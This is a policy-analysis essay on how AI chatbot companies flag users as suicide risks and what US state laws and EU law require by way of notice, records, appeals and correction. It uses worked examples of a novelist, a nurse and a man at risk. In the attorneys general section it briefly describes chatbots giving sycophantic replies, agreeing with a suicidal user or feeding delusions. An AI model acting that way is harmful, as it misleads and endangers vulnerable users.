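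The number of detections would have been useful alongside the number of referrals, because a large gap between the two could have shown that a company was flagging people without offering them help. Neither version required companies to report precision or recall, though an auditor might have examined them.

SB 243 requires companies to tell flagged users much less than they must tell the public. A company must show a suicidal user a referral, but it doesn't have to explain that a classifier prompted it, and it can send the conversation to a reviewer without telling the user. Someone injured because a company broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But a novelist who saw the hotline number and later learned that a reviewer had read her chapter couldn't sue under this law over the lack of notice, because the law doesn't require notice.

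### New York and the laws of 2026

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, before California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), a company can't offer an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The maximum penalty is $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. None of the law's sections, listed in the New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), covers reporting, so New York doesn't require companies to publish statistics.

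More states followed in 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that twelve states enacted companion chatbot laws in the first half of the year, but it names only eleven, including California and New York, whose first laws date from 2025. It reports that all of these laws require companies to give suicidal users a referral. Connecticut's and Rhode Island's laws also cover threats to other people. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) includes a narrower Tennessee law that prohibits AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals.

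Oregon and Washington followed California in requiring a count, although the details differ.

| State | What the company counts | Where the public can find it | When the law or duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Crisis referrals in the previous calendar year | Website of the Office of Suicide Prevention | July 2027 (reports) |
| Oregon | Crisis referrals in the previous calendar year | A public website, by 31 December each year | January 2027 (law) |
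| Washington | Crisis referrals in the previous calendar year | The company's website and app | January 2027 (law) |
| New York | Nothing | Nowhere | November 2025 (law) |

Adding or ranking the three states' referral counts could be misleading. Washington includes eating disorders in its definition of self-harm, so a company may issue more referrals there. California's law doesn't expressly limit the count to users in California, so one referral could appear in several states' totals. It is also unclear whether companies should count referrals from before Washington's law takes effect, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. None of the three states requires companies to report error rates.

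Oregon's law also requires the company to follow clinical best practice in deciding how the chatbot will intervene further if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Gluck points out that the law doesn't define "additional intervention". It could mean asking what is stopping the user from calling, which helped on Koko, or something that the user never sees.

California's AB 1988 went further toward telling users that they had been flagged. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the April 2026 version, which required warnings and then a compulsory pause in the chat after two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours. Users would almost certainly notice the pause, and the warning could explain the reason for it. But if the classifier misclassified a novelist's fiction as a credible crisis on two consecutive days, the novelist would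 lose access to the chatbot during the pause.

### Adam's Law and the duty to tell a child

California's second companion chatbot law, SB 1119, comes closest to requiring individual notice. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, publicly supported the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

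Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The requirement is narrower in the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces. It begins only when the company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. The company must then do at least one of two things:

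- notify the parent, if the child's account is linked to the parent's and the notification doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so
- give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with the 988 crisis line or an equivalent

A company that chooses only the crisis line doesn't have to tell the child about the flag, but if it chooses to notify the parent, it must tell the child too. The text doesn't specify whether the child must hear first. The company must also tell children with linked accounts in advance, in language suited to their age, that it may notify a parent. Under California's rules, then, a published policy can't replace telling the child when the company contacts her family.

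A separate section requires the company to notify a parent, if practicable, when it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves based on conversations with the chatbot, even if it had previously offered only the crisis line. After such an event, or after an earlier alert to a parent, the company must keep for at least three years any conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it.

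If a company mistakes a sixteen-year-old's short story for a plan and alerts her mother, it may have to keep the story for three years as a record of risk. The girl would know about the alert, but the law doesn't require the company to tell her about the record or to note on it that the alert was wrong.

Adam's Law also gives the public more information. Companies that let children use their chatbots must publish a policy describing how the chatbot responds when it detects harm. By 2029, and every two years after that, large companies must have an independent auditor check their compliance, including whether they tested how well their protections work. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The public will see only a high-level summary of the audit, because the full report is confidential when the state's attorney general obtains it. Auditors could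 ask for the classifier's precision and recall, but the law doesn't require them to report either figure.

Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027. They concern children, so adults have no comparable right to be told when their trusted contact receives an alert.

### Whether a crisis flag is health data in Europe

The GDPR protects people in the EU when they use any chatbot, not only companion chatbots. Its strictest rules apply to special categories of data, which include health data. Article 4 defines health data as personal data related to a person's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status.

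A flag on the man who believes his family would be better off without him seems to meet this definition. Three rulings of the EU's Court of Justice weaken any objection from the company that the flag is only a guess. In a Lithuanian case about officials' published declarations (C-184/20, 2022), the Court held that data can be sensitive even if the sensitive information must be deduced from them. The names of officials' partners counted as sensitive because readers could infer sexual orientation from them.

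In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court stated that the protection of special categories of data doesn't depend on whether the revealed information is correct. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), it held that online orders from a pharmacy were health data even though the medicines might have been for someone other than the customer. A crisis flag is similar, since the suicidal words might be someone else's.

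The novelist's flag is a harder case. If everyone who mentions suicide gets the same hotline number, a company could reasonably argue that giving it to her reveals nothing about her. That argument fails once the company records "possible suicide risk" on her account or sends the chapter to a reviewer who looks for people in danger, because the company is then using the flag as information about her mental health, even if it is false.

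Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing health data unless an exception applies. The exception for protecting someone's life covers only people who are physically or legally incapable of consenting. That excludes most people typing to a chatbot, including many who are suicidal. Another exception covers substantial public interest, but a company would need an EU or national law that allows the processing. The United Kingdom, which has its own version of the GDPR, has a law that permits some processing without consent to protect children and adults at risk.

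Without such a law, a company would probably have to ask users for explicit consent to crisis detection, since accepting general terms of service is unlikely to be enough. Some users would refuse, and they might include some of those most at risk.

Facebook avoided the problem by excluding the EU when it expanded its suicide detection software in November 2017. It said the software would eventually be available everywhere else, and journalists attributed the exclusion to European privacy law. The exclusion protected EU users' data but also denied them whatever help the software would have provided.

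### What a European user can find out

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require companies to tell people what they do with personal data, including the purposes, the recipients and how long they keep the data. Article 13 covers data that a company collects from the person, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that Article 14 also covers data a company generates itself (C-169/23). That case concerned a Covid immunity certificate based on records from another authority, so the ruling may not extend to a flag generated from the user's own words.

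Even if it does, Article 14 requires the company to disclose the categories of data, not each item. A privacy notice stating that the company infers signs of self-harm and may share them with reviewers could be enough. It would have to reach the user within a month, or by the time the company first discloses the data to another recipient. The novelist couldn't tell from such a general notice whether the company had flagged her.

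Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask whether a company holds data about them and receive a copy, so a user could use it to find out whether she was flagged. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the EU Court of Justice decided that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam answers are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a classifier's assessment of a user should be her personal data, as long as the company has stored it and can link it to her.

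Two further rulings would help the novelist. In *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21, 2023), the Court held that people can normally learn the actual recipients of their data, not just categories such as "service providers". In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), a bank employee who was also a customer wanted to know who had looked at his account. The Court held that he could learn when and why people had consulted his data, but normally not which employees had done so. On that reasoning, the novelist could ask whether anyone read her chapter, when and why.

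The company normally has one month to answer and can take two more for complex requests. An answer on that schedule would come too late to stop a reviewer from reading the chapter. She also has to ask, although she doesn't need to suspect anything first and could send the same request every January. If the company had already deleted the flag, it would have nothing to give her. Storing flags only briefly is easier to defend on privacy grounds, but it also makes the company harder to check.

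Californians have a similar right. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that its privacy law lets consumers see inferences businesses have generated about them, with some exceptions. Adam's Law leaves this right in place for parents who ask for their child's data.

Article 16 of the GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data. Under *Nowak*, accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. If the purpose is to identify people at risk, a flag on someone who isn't at risk is inaccurate for that purpose, even if the classifier really did give the novelist's chapter a high score. Article 16 also lets people complete an incomplete record with a statement of their own, so the novelist could add a sentence explaining the chapter.

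(The European Commission proposed amending parts of the GDPR in November 2025, including the rules on automated decisions, so anyone relying on these articles should check the current text.)

### When a flag becomes an automated decision

Article 22 gives people stronger protection against decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal effect on them or "similarly significantly" affect them. Such decisions are allowed only in limited circumstances, and if they use health data, the company needs explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest. The person can usually also demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

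The *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21, 2023) is the best guide to whether a score counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay loans and sold the scores to banks. It argued that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract with someone. In this case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

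A crisis score could therefore be a decision, but most of what follows a flag would fail one of the other tests.

| What the company does | Solely automated? | Similarly significant effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a helpline number | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Routes one message to another model | Yes | Probably not |
| Routes a user's messages for months | Yes | Arguable, especially for paid work |
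| Alerts a parent or friend after human review | Only if the review is a formality | Probably |
| Closes an account without human review | Yes | Often |

Routing a single message to another model affects a user much less than refusing them a loan. A novelist who pays for one model and receives another every working day has a stronger argument that the effect is serious, as does someone who loses the chatbot's help with a disability application.

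An alert can have a significant effect. It might save someone's life, or tell an abusive father that his son is vulnerable. OpenAI says that people review flags before it sends alerts, which may keep the alerts outside Article 22. *SCHUFA* could support a challenge to that position if reviewers almost always follow the classifier. The score in that case passed from one company to another, though, while OpenAI's reviewers work within OpenAI's own process. Still, guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 requires meaningful human involvement, which a reviewer who approves everything doesn't provide.

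The share of flags that reviewers approve can be useful in an individual's case. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 flags and approve 990. The classifier may be excellent, or the reviewers may be deferring to it, and someone contesting an alert would have reason to ask which. If the reviewers approve 500 instead, it is much harder to argue that the computer decided alone. A published approval rate wouldn't identify who received an alert, but it could help that person establish which rights they have.

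If Article 22 applies, the person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic of the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might help. For the novelist, the explanation might be that the classifier would not have flagged the chapter without the narrator's farewell letter.

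A company might fear that such explanations would teach people to evade detection. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the Court requires it to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests case by case. The same procedure might work for claims about evasion, but the ruling didn't address them.

### Two European rules that mostly don't apply

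The EU AI Act's notice rule for emotion recognition appears not to cover chatbots that flag users based only on what they write. Article 50 requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, but Article 3 defines such systems as ones that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial images. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, analyzing how someone types counts as emotion recognition, but analyzing the content of a written text doesn't.

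This rule therefore doesn't cover a classifier that reads the man's messages, though it could cover one that detects despair from his voice or typing rhythm. The distinction makes little sense from his point of view, because a written statement that he has a plan reveals far more than a tired voice. Even when the rule applies, the company only has to tell him that the system is operating, not how it classified him.

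The EU's Digital Services Act requires a better form of notice, but for content moderation rather than crisis detection. Under Article 17, hosting services must give users a specific statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content or suspend an account. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, whether the company used automated means, and how to challenge the decision.

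Article 17 protects users of hosting services, which store information at their users' request. Chatbots store conversations, but lawyers disagree about whether this makes them hosting services. The article also covers only restrictions that a company imposes because content is illegal or breaks its terms, and being suicidal is neither illegal content nor a breach of terms. If a company closes the novelist's account because it thinks she asked for forbidden information about self-harm, Article 17 might apply. It almost certainly doesn't apply if the company shows her a hotline number or passes her chapter to a reviewer without telling her.

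Article 15 of the same Act requires most online intermediaries to publish yearly reports on content moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated tools. A crisis classifier that only offers help probably isn't content moderation, because its purpose isn't to find illegal or forbidden content. But California could use Article 15 as a model for a similar requirement in SB 243.

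### The attorneys general and the data breach model

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from American states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They wanted commitments by 16 January 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). Among other things, they asked the companies to "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" who had been exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs.

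This notice concerns what the chatbot wrote, not whether the user was flagged as in crisis. MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* reports that the letter defines sycophantic outputs as ones that exploit a user's quirks, such as by flattering them, validating their doubts or urging impulsive actions. Delusional outputs are false or likely to mislead. To find these outputs, a company would need a classifier that checks the chatbot's replies, like the ones Akpinar and colleagues built, rather than one that looks for signs of crisis in users' messages.

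The two kinds of notice would often reach different people. If the man writes that his family would be better off without him and the chatbot agrees, the company should tell him that the reply was harmful. If the chatbot responds well, the letter asks for no notice, even if a classifier has flagged him and a reviewer has read the whole conversation. A user should also get a notice if the chatbot persuades her that her worthless invention will make her rich, even though no crisis classifier has flagged her.

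The attorneys general also asked companies to inform the public, and the law firm Fox Rothschild lists independent audits, a commitment to publish safety test results, and published timelines for detecting and responding to harmful outputs. The attorneys general evidently didn't regard these as a replacement for telling the people affected. Their letter can't create a new legal duty, but they argued that state laws already require companies to warn users about risks and avoid deceptive practices.

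Data breach law may already require a company whose customer records are stolen to tell each affected customer promptly and directly. The customer can then change a password or watch for fraud. This model suits harmful chatbot replies fairly well, because the company is responsible for the reply and can point to the exact words. A user who learns that the chatbot was wrong to encourage him to stop his medication can call his doctor.

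The breach-notice model suits crisis flags less well, because a flag is a guess about the user's state of mind rather than an event. The guess may be wrong, and being told about it may upset her. The company also hasn't necessarily done anything wrong by flagging her. The model fits better when a flag leads to human review or an alert. Those are events, so the company can tell the user who received her words and when, without claiming that she is ill.

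Under Article 34 of the EU's GDPR, a company must tell people directly about a data breach that is likely to put their rights at high risk. It may make a public announcement instead if contacting them would take disproportionate effort, but the announcement must inform them in an "equally effective manner". A company that loses all its customers' records can meet this standard, because every customer who reads the announcement knows that it applies to them.

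A chatbot company that has flagged 0.15% of its users can't meet the notice requirement by publishing that figure, because a user who reads it still wouldn't know whether she was flagged. The company would also struggle to claim that contacting her takes disproportionate effort, because it can show her a message in the service she already uses.

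## Contesting a wrong crisis flag

Suppose ChatGPT tells the novelist that it flagged her chapter as a possible sign of suicide risk, and she knows the flag is wrong. Her objection can achieve something only if six conditions hold:

1. She knows about the flag.
2. The company has a record of it, and she can see what the system inferred and from which passage.
3. There is a standard for deciding whether the flag is wrong.
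4. Someone with the power to change the result considers her objection.
5. The company can offer a remedy if she is right.
6. The correction reaches everyone who received the flag.

If the company publishes only aggregate figures, she never learns about the flag, so she has nothing to dispute. Even if she guesses, perhaps because a helpline number appeared, she has no record to point to. She can tell the support team that her chapter is fiction, but she doesn't know whether the system flagged the chapter, a question she asked last month, or nothing at all. (In Europe she could request the record, but the answer may take a month.)

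The standard is the only one of the six that a company can supply just by publishing it. The novelist can argue that her flag is wrong if the published standard is that the writer must appear to be at risk. If the conversation only has to mention suicide, her flag is correct, and she can object only to what the company did with it. Anthropic's classifier flags fiction on purpose, so on Claude she would probably lose a dispute about the flag itself.

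The company can easily forget to pass on the correction. By the time the user objects, the flag may have led to a label on her account, a reviewer's note, a summary that the chatbot reads in later chats, and a message to her sister. The company may also have added the flagged chapter to its training examples as a real crisis. Unless someone corrects that example too, it could teach the classifier to repeat the mistake.

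### What users can appeal

OpenAI and Anthropic both explain how to appeal decisions that restrict an account. OpenAI lets users request a review of a warning, suspension or closure through a link in the email that announces it. For warnings and closures, it asks them to explain why they think the decision was a mistake. Anthropic has an appeal form for people whose accounts it has banned, and an email address for people who think they got a warning by mistake. Neither company mentions crisis flags in these instructions.

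OpenAI assures users that discussing a sensitive topic doesn't by itself lead to permanent account closure. That should comfort the novelist, but it doesn't help her remove a flag.

For alerts to a trusted contact, OpenAI meets the first condition because it promises to tell users before it sends a conversation to human review. As of August 2026, the sample alert in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* also warned the contact that the system may have misread the conversation. OpenAI described no way to appeal the flag there, but it invited feedback on the feature through a chat bubble.

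A user can remove the contact, but according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, the contact then gets a message about the removal. After a mistaken alert, this could make matters worse, because the novelist's sister would read that the novelist may be suicidal and then that the novelist has removed her as a contact.

Teenagers have a similar problem. Parents with questions about an alert can contact the support team, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, but OpenAI describes no way for the teenager to dispute it. In *Introducing parental controls*, OpenAI says it may sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, and that it prefers this to staying silent. This is a reasonable way to set a threshold, but it means OpenAI expects to alert some parents by mistake, and those families need a way to correct the record.

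Claude's users can dismiss the crisis banner, which then doesn't reappear for about two hours. Anthropic promises no consequences for an account "based on your decision to access resources". The promise covers using a helpline, so users can't tell from it whether the company keeps a record of the flag.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have internal procedures for correcting crisis flags, and a support agent may well pass a complaint to someone who can act on it, but users can't count on a procedure they don't know about.

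### Why age is easier to prove

OpenAI also predicts whether ChatGPT users are under 18, using signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they are active. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a much fuller procedure for correcting this label. If an updated prediction moves an adult into the teen version, the adult gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT, keeps the account, and can check the current age category in the settings. To correct the category, the adult gives a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an identity-checking company. If Persona confirms the person's age, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and OpenAI stops predicting that user's age.

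OpenAI promised in *Our approach to age prediction* that wrongly classified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. In practice, the option doesn't appear on every account, although adults reclassified by an updated prediction can use it at any time. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* also explains how teenagers can verify their age if ChatGPT wrongly treats them as adults.

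This works because official documents record people's ages, a stranger can check them in minutes, and an adult today will still be an adult tomorrow. No document can prove that someone isn't in crisis. A psychiatrist could write that the man who believes his family would be better off without him showed no suicidal intent on Tuesday, but the man could be in danger by Friday. He would also have to give the company more information about his health than the flag contained. A publishing contract would prove the novelist's profession, but it wouldn't show that the novelist isn't suicidal.

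For the same reason, a company shouldn't permanently stop checking a user who wins a dispute about a crisis flag, as OpenAI does when the dispute is about age. It also doesn't need the same proof from someone the classifier missed. If that person writes "I'm not safe tonight", the chatbot can believe them immediately, because offering help to someone who doesn't need it does little harm compared with the harm that can follow from believing someone who says "I'm fine".

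The rest of the procedure would suit crisis flags well. A company could tell users when it labels them, show the current label in the settings, keep the service running during a dispute, and explain what will change if the user wins the dispute.

### When people deny being at risk

Many people who are at risk of suicide deny it, so believing everyone who says that their flag is wrong would be the simplest procedure but would clear some correct flags. *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation* (Obegi, 2021) reviewed 22 papers and found that about half of people with suicidal thoughts denied them in interviews. About half of those who died by suicide, and about 30% of those who attempted it, had denied such thoughts in the preceding week or month.

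*Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (Psychiatric News, 2021) reports that nearly 60% of people who disclosed suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. If a chatbot user writes at midnight about dying and tells the company's reviewer in the morning that it was nothing, he is doing what most of those people did. Some of them may really have felt better by then, since suicidal thoughts can come and go quickly.

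*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies of whether people who expressed suicidal thoughts later died by suicide. About 60% of those who died had not expressed such thoughts when assessed earlier. In studies outside psychiatric care, the figure was nearly 80%.

These results also show that a reviewer should take little reassurance from someone having expressed no suicidal thoughts. This was true of 59% of the people who died by suicide and 86% of those who didn't, so it multiplies the odds of a later suicide by 0.59/0.86, or about 0.69, a fall of less than a third. But many of the studies followed people for years, and suicidal thoughts may have begun long after the assessment, so the figure is a poor guide to whether the man is safe tonight.

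Estimates of how many people disclose suicidal thoughts vary widely. Litschi, Lancaster and colleagues write in *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* (2025) that more than half of people with suicidal thoughts or behavior may never disclose them. But Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues found in *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (2024) that 75.6% of 1,074 surveyed adults who had had suicidal thoughts had told someone. Their survey couldn't count people who also hid their thoughts from the researchers, and telling a friend once is easier than admitting suicidal thoughts to a company's reviewer.

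How a company asks also matters. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 people answered no when researchers asked whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves. In follow-up questions, 46 of them (14%) said they had thought that they should, or maybe should, do it. A company that relied on a button marked "This isn't about me" would make the same mistake of trusting one yes-or-no answer.

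The share of people disputing a crisis flag who are in fact at risk depends on how accurate the flags were, and none of these studies shows that it is half. Suppose a company asks everyone it flags whether they are at risk. If everyone who isn't at risk says no, and half of those who are at risk also say no, the share of "no" answers that are wrong still depends on how many of the flags were correct.

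| Precision of the flags | Chance that someone who denies being at risk is at risk |
|---|---|
| 12% | 6% |
| 57% | 40% |
| 93% | 87% |

The denial halves the odds in every row. At 57% precision, the chance that the flag is correct falls only to 40%, compared with 21% in the earlier example, where only a tenth of the real cases disputed their flag. A reviewer should therefore give a denial some weight, but not treat it as proof of safety. Treating the denial as a symptom is the opposite mistake, because if both admitting and denying the risk confirm the flag, the user has no way to contest it.

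### Disputing the label and disputing the treatment

A company can avoid much of this difficulty by treating "I'm not at risk" and "I want my usual model back" as separate complaints. Whether the label is right depends on the user's state of mind, but the company can often change how it treats the user without settling that question. OpenAI already handles some complaints this way. According to *Why was my ChatGPT prompt blocked*, users who think ChatGPT wrongly blocked a prompt can contact support, which can consider the request without diagnosing the user.

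| What the user asks for | Can the company safely agree? |
|---|---|
| Stop showing the banner in this chat | Yes, if the helpline number stays easy to find |
| Switch back to the model she chose | Usually, if that model also handles crises well |
| Add her explanation to the record | Yes |
| Withdraw the label | Yes, if the conversation supports her explanation or the label is out of date |
| Cancel an alert to a relative | Not because of a denial alone |
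| Record that she is not at risk | No |

Withdrawing the label "possible suicide risk" only means that the company no longer relies on it. Recording "no suicide risk" would be a claim about the user's mind that nobody can verify, and it could cause the system to miss an important later message.

Users may also answer more honestly if they can change how they are treated without first denying the risk. The man, for example, has one less reason to lie if he can dismiss a banner without claiming to be well. *When the clinician becomes the manager* (2026) cites a study of therapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts, in which 70% said they feared practical consequences, mainly involuntary hospitalization. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller.

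A company that deleted every disputed label would lose some accurate ones. *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure*, a study of more than 23,000 hospital encounters, identified 74 cases in which young patients who had disclosed a suicide attempt denied it at a later visit. An old record can be more accurate than a new denial. But those patients had described the attempts themselves, whereas a crisis label may be only a classifier's prediction. These cases are a reason to check what the user wrote before deleting a label, but not to keep every label indefinitely.

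### Three disputes

In this example, a classifier flags the novelist, the man, and a nurse who asks which of her patients are most at risk of an overdose after they go home and what warning signs their families should watch for. All three object to being flagged.

| What the dispute needs | Novelist | Nurse | Man at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the flag | A notice, since she may mistake its effects for a bad reply | A notice, since she may think the chatbot refuses all such questions | A notice, although he may already suspect it |
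| Record | The chapter and what the system inferred from it | Her questions and what the system inferred from them | His messages and their dates |
| Standard | Whether the writer is at risk, not the narrator | Whether she is at risk, not her patients | Whether he is at risk now |
| Someone to decide | A reviewer who can see the rest of the manuscript | A reviewer who understands clinical questions | A reviewer trained in suicide prevention |
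| Remedy | No label, and her usual model | No label, and an answer to her question | His objection on the record, and more say over the help he gets |
| Correction elsewhere | A message to anyone the company alerted | A message to anyone the company alerted | No message that he is safe |

A fair reviewer would check the novelist's explanation against evidence in the text, such as earlier chapters, a narrator with another name, and requests for editing. If the evidence supports her, the reviewer could withdraw the label without deciding whether she is well. If the company had alerted her sister, it could write to the sister that the passage came from fiction. The novelist might also want to mark the whole project as fiction. The company could use this as context for later chapters, but it should keep checking them, because she might start writing about herself.

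The nurse's explanation is harder to verify, because a few questions give a reviewer less context than a manuscript, and someone in danger could pretend to be a nurse. But the reviewer doesn't need to confirm her job. Her questions are about other people's risk, so the reviewer can withdraw the label unless something else in the conversation suggests that she is in danger. The chatbot can then give her information that is safe to give anyone, including the warning signs, and still refuse what it would refuse everyone.

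Work material causes similar mistakes outside crisis detection. In the OpenAI forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a cybersecurity recruiter described losing an account after pasting in candidates' résumés. The recruiter appealed, got what looked like a standard rejection, and concluded that nobody had read the explanation. The story is unverified. If the recruiter is right, the appeal form gave little protection because nobody considered the objection.

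The man's case is the hardest because the reviewer has only his words and his denial. In *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, Berman studied the records of 157 patients who died by suicide, some of whom had denied suicidal thoughts when a clinician last asked. Signs recorded for most of the 157 included earlier suicidal thoughts or attempts, anxiety or agitation, and trouble sleeping. A reviewer should look for these signs in the rest of the conversation, though many anxious people who sleep badly are not suicidal.

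A fair reviewer could keep the helpline number and the careful replies, add the man's denial to the record, and set a date for the label to expire. The chatbot could also ask him what is going on. Obegi told Psychiatric News that when patients disclose suicidal thoughts, clinicians tend to assess the risk right away, when they should first ask what is causing so much pain. The reviewer should base any decision about an alert on everything the man wrote. His denial shouldn't automatically stop the alert or be the reason for sending it.

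A crisis flag may be out of date by the time the user contests it. If so, the reviewer can remove it without deciding whether it was ever correct.

### What published figures could do for them

If the company published a precision of 12%, as in the earlier example with 99% specificity, all three users would learn that a flag is weak evidence. The novelist and the nurse could cite the figure to argue that the company shouldn't alert anyone based on a flag alone. A reviewer who knew the precision would be less likely to start by assuming the classifier was right.

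The man, whose flag is correct, could cite the same figure, so a reviewer couldn't use it to tell whose flag was wrong.

An overturn rate, the share of disputes that succeed, would help users decide whether to dispute a flag. Anthropic publishes the counts needed to calculate this rate for banned accounts. The 2024 figures below come from its *Platform Security* (2025), and the 2026 figures from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). For late 2025, Anthropic gives the number of bans, and the campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces the company's appeal counts on its page *Public Data. Public Sources*.

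| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

About 3.5% of banned users appealed in each period, but an appeal was roughly three times as likely to succeed in 2026 as in late 2025. The company may have made more mistakes as bans rose almost eightfold, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or it may have banned people for different reasons. The table shows that appeals sometimes succeed, but a banned user can't use it to judge whether her own appeal should succeed.

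A low overturn rate, like a high approval rate, could mean that the classifier is accurate or that reviewers defer to it. Publishing the classifier's precision would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the company flags 1,000 people with 12% precision, so 120 are at risk and 880 are not. Even if all 120 dispute their flags and only a tenth of the others do, 88 of the 208 disputes, or 42%, should succeed. If the company reported a 5% overturn rate, outsiders would have good reason to think its reviewers were rejecting valid objections.

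That could lead the company to fix its review process, but the novelist would still need someone to reconsider her flag. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, another unverified post on OpenAI's forum, a student described losing an account in June during what looked like a system error. Many other users had already received an email admitting the mistake and regained their accounts, but the student had appealed by email for days without a reply.

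## Designs between silent flagging and explicit notice

A company has many options between staying silent and telling a user "our system thinks you may be suicidal". Some chatbots show a helpline banner, or warn users before alerting someone they know. The table also includes designs marked "proposal", which no major chatbot appears to use for crisis flags.

| Design | What triggers it | What the user sees | What she can do | How it fails |
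|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's banner | Possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction about suicide | Helplines and a safety plan | Use it or dismiss it | After a needless banner, a needed one may not appear for two hours |
| Gemini's hotline card | Signs of a suicide or self-harm crisis | A one-touch link to a hotline | Call, text or chat | It stays in view of people who don't need it |
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | A serious concern about suicide, if she has named a contact | A warning that the contact may hear | Reach the contact first | Few people may know it exists |
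| Alerts to parents | A serious concern on a teenager's linked account | Possibly nothing beforehand | Talk to the parent | The alert is late, missing or wrong |
| Model label with a reason (proposal) | A switch to another model | Why the model changed | Switch back | People stop reading labels |
| Check-in question tied to the flag (proposal) | Any flag | A question about whether the text is about her | Explain | People at risk may deny it |
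| Log in account settings (proposal) | A stored flag | What the system recorded and who read it | Correct it | She never looks, or someone else does |
| Delayed notice (proposal) | An action taken without warning | A message afterwards | Correct the record | It comes too late to prevent harm |
| Preference set in advance (proposal) | A flag, handled as she chose while well | Whatever she asked for | Change her choice | Most people never choose |

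### Banners

A user who is shown Claude's banner by mistake only has to click to dismiss it, and Anthropic designed its system with that in mind. The company explains on its help page that it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone who could use it.

The help page now also offers a tool from the nonprofit Koko for making a safety plan, a short personal guide that lists someone's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Making the plan takes about five minutes, and Anthropic sends Koko nothing from the conversation. The tool may suit people who are miserable but have no plan to die, whom a classifier could easily flag by mistake. Anthropic recommends making the plan when feeling steadier, so it can be useful to someone who isn't in crisis.

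The banner's main weakness is that it stays hidden for about two hours after a user sees it, a delay meant to make it less annoying. Suppose the novelist pastes in her chapter at nine in the evening and dismisses the banner. At ten she stops writing and tells Claude that she feels the way her narrator does. The mistaken flag started the quiet period, so the banner won't return until about eleven, even though she needs it now. Claude may still mention a helpline in its reply, and she can open the helpline directory herself. Anthropic could end the quiet period early when a conversation changes from fiction to the user's own life, if its classifier can tell the two apart.

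Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes two displays in Gemini. One is for conversations where a user may need information about mental health, and the other, which has a one-touch link to a hotline, is for a potential suicide or self-harm crisis. Once the second appears, the hotline option stays available for the rest of the conversation. This closes the two-hour gap, but the novelist would have the hotline option on screen all evening while she worked on her manuscript. Someone who knew about both displays could also tell roughly how serious a risk the system had detected. Claude's users can't tell, because the same banner appears for fiction and for suicidal thoughts.

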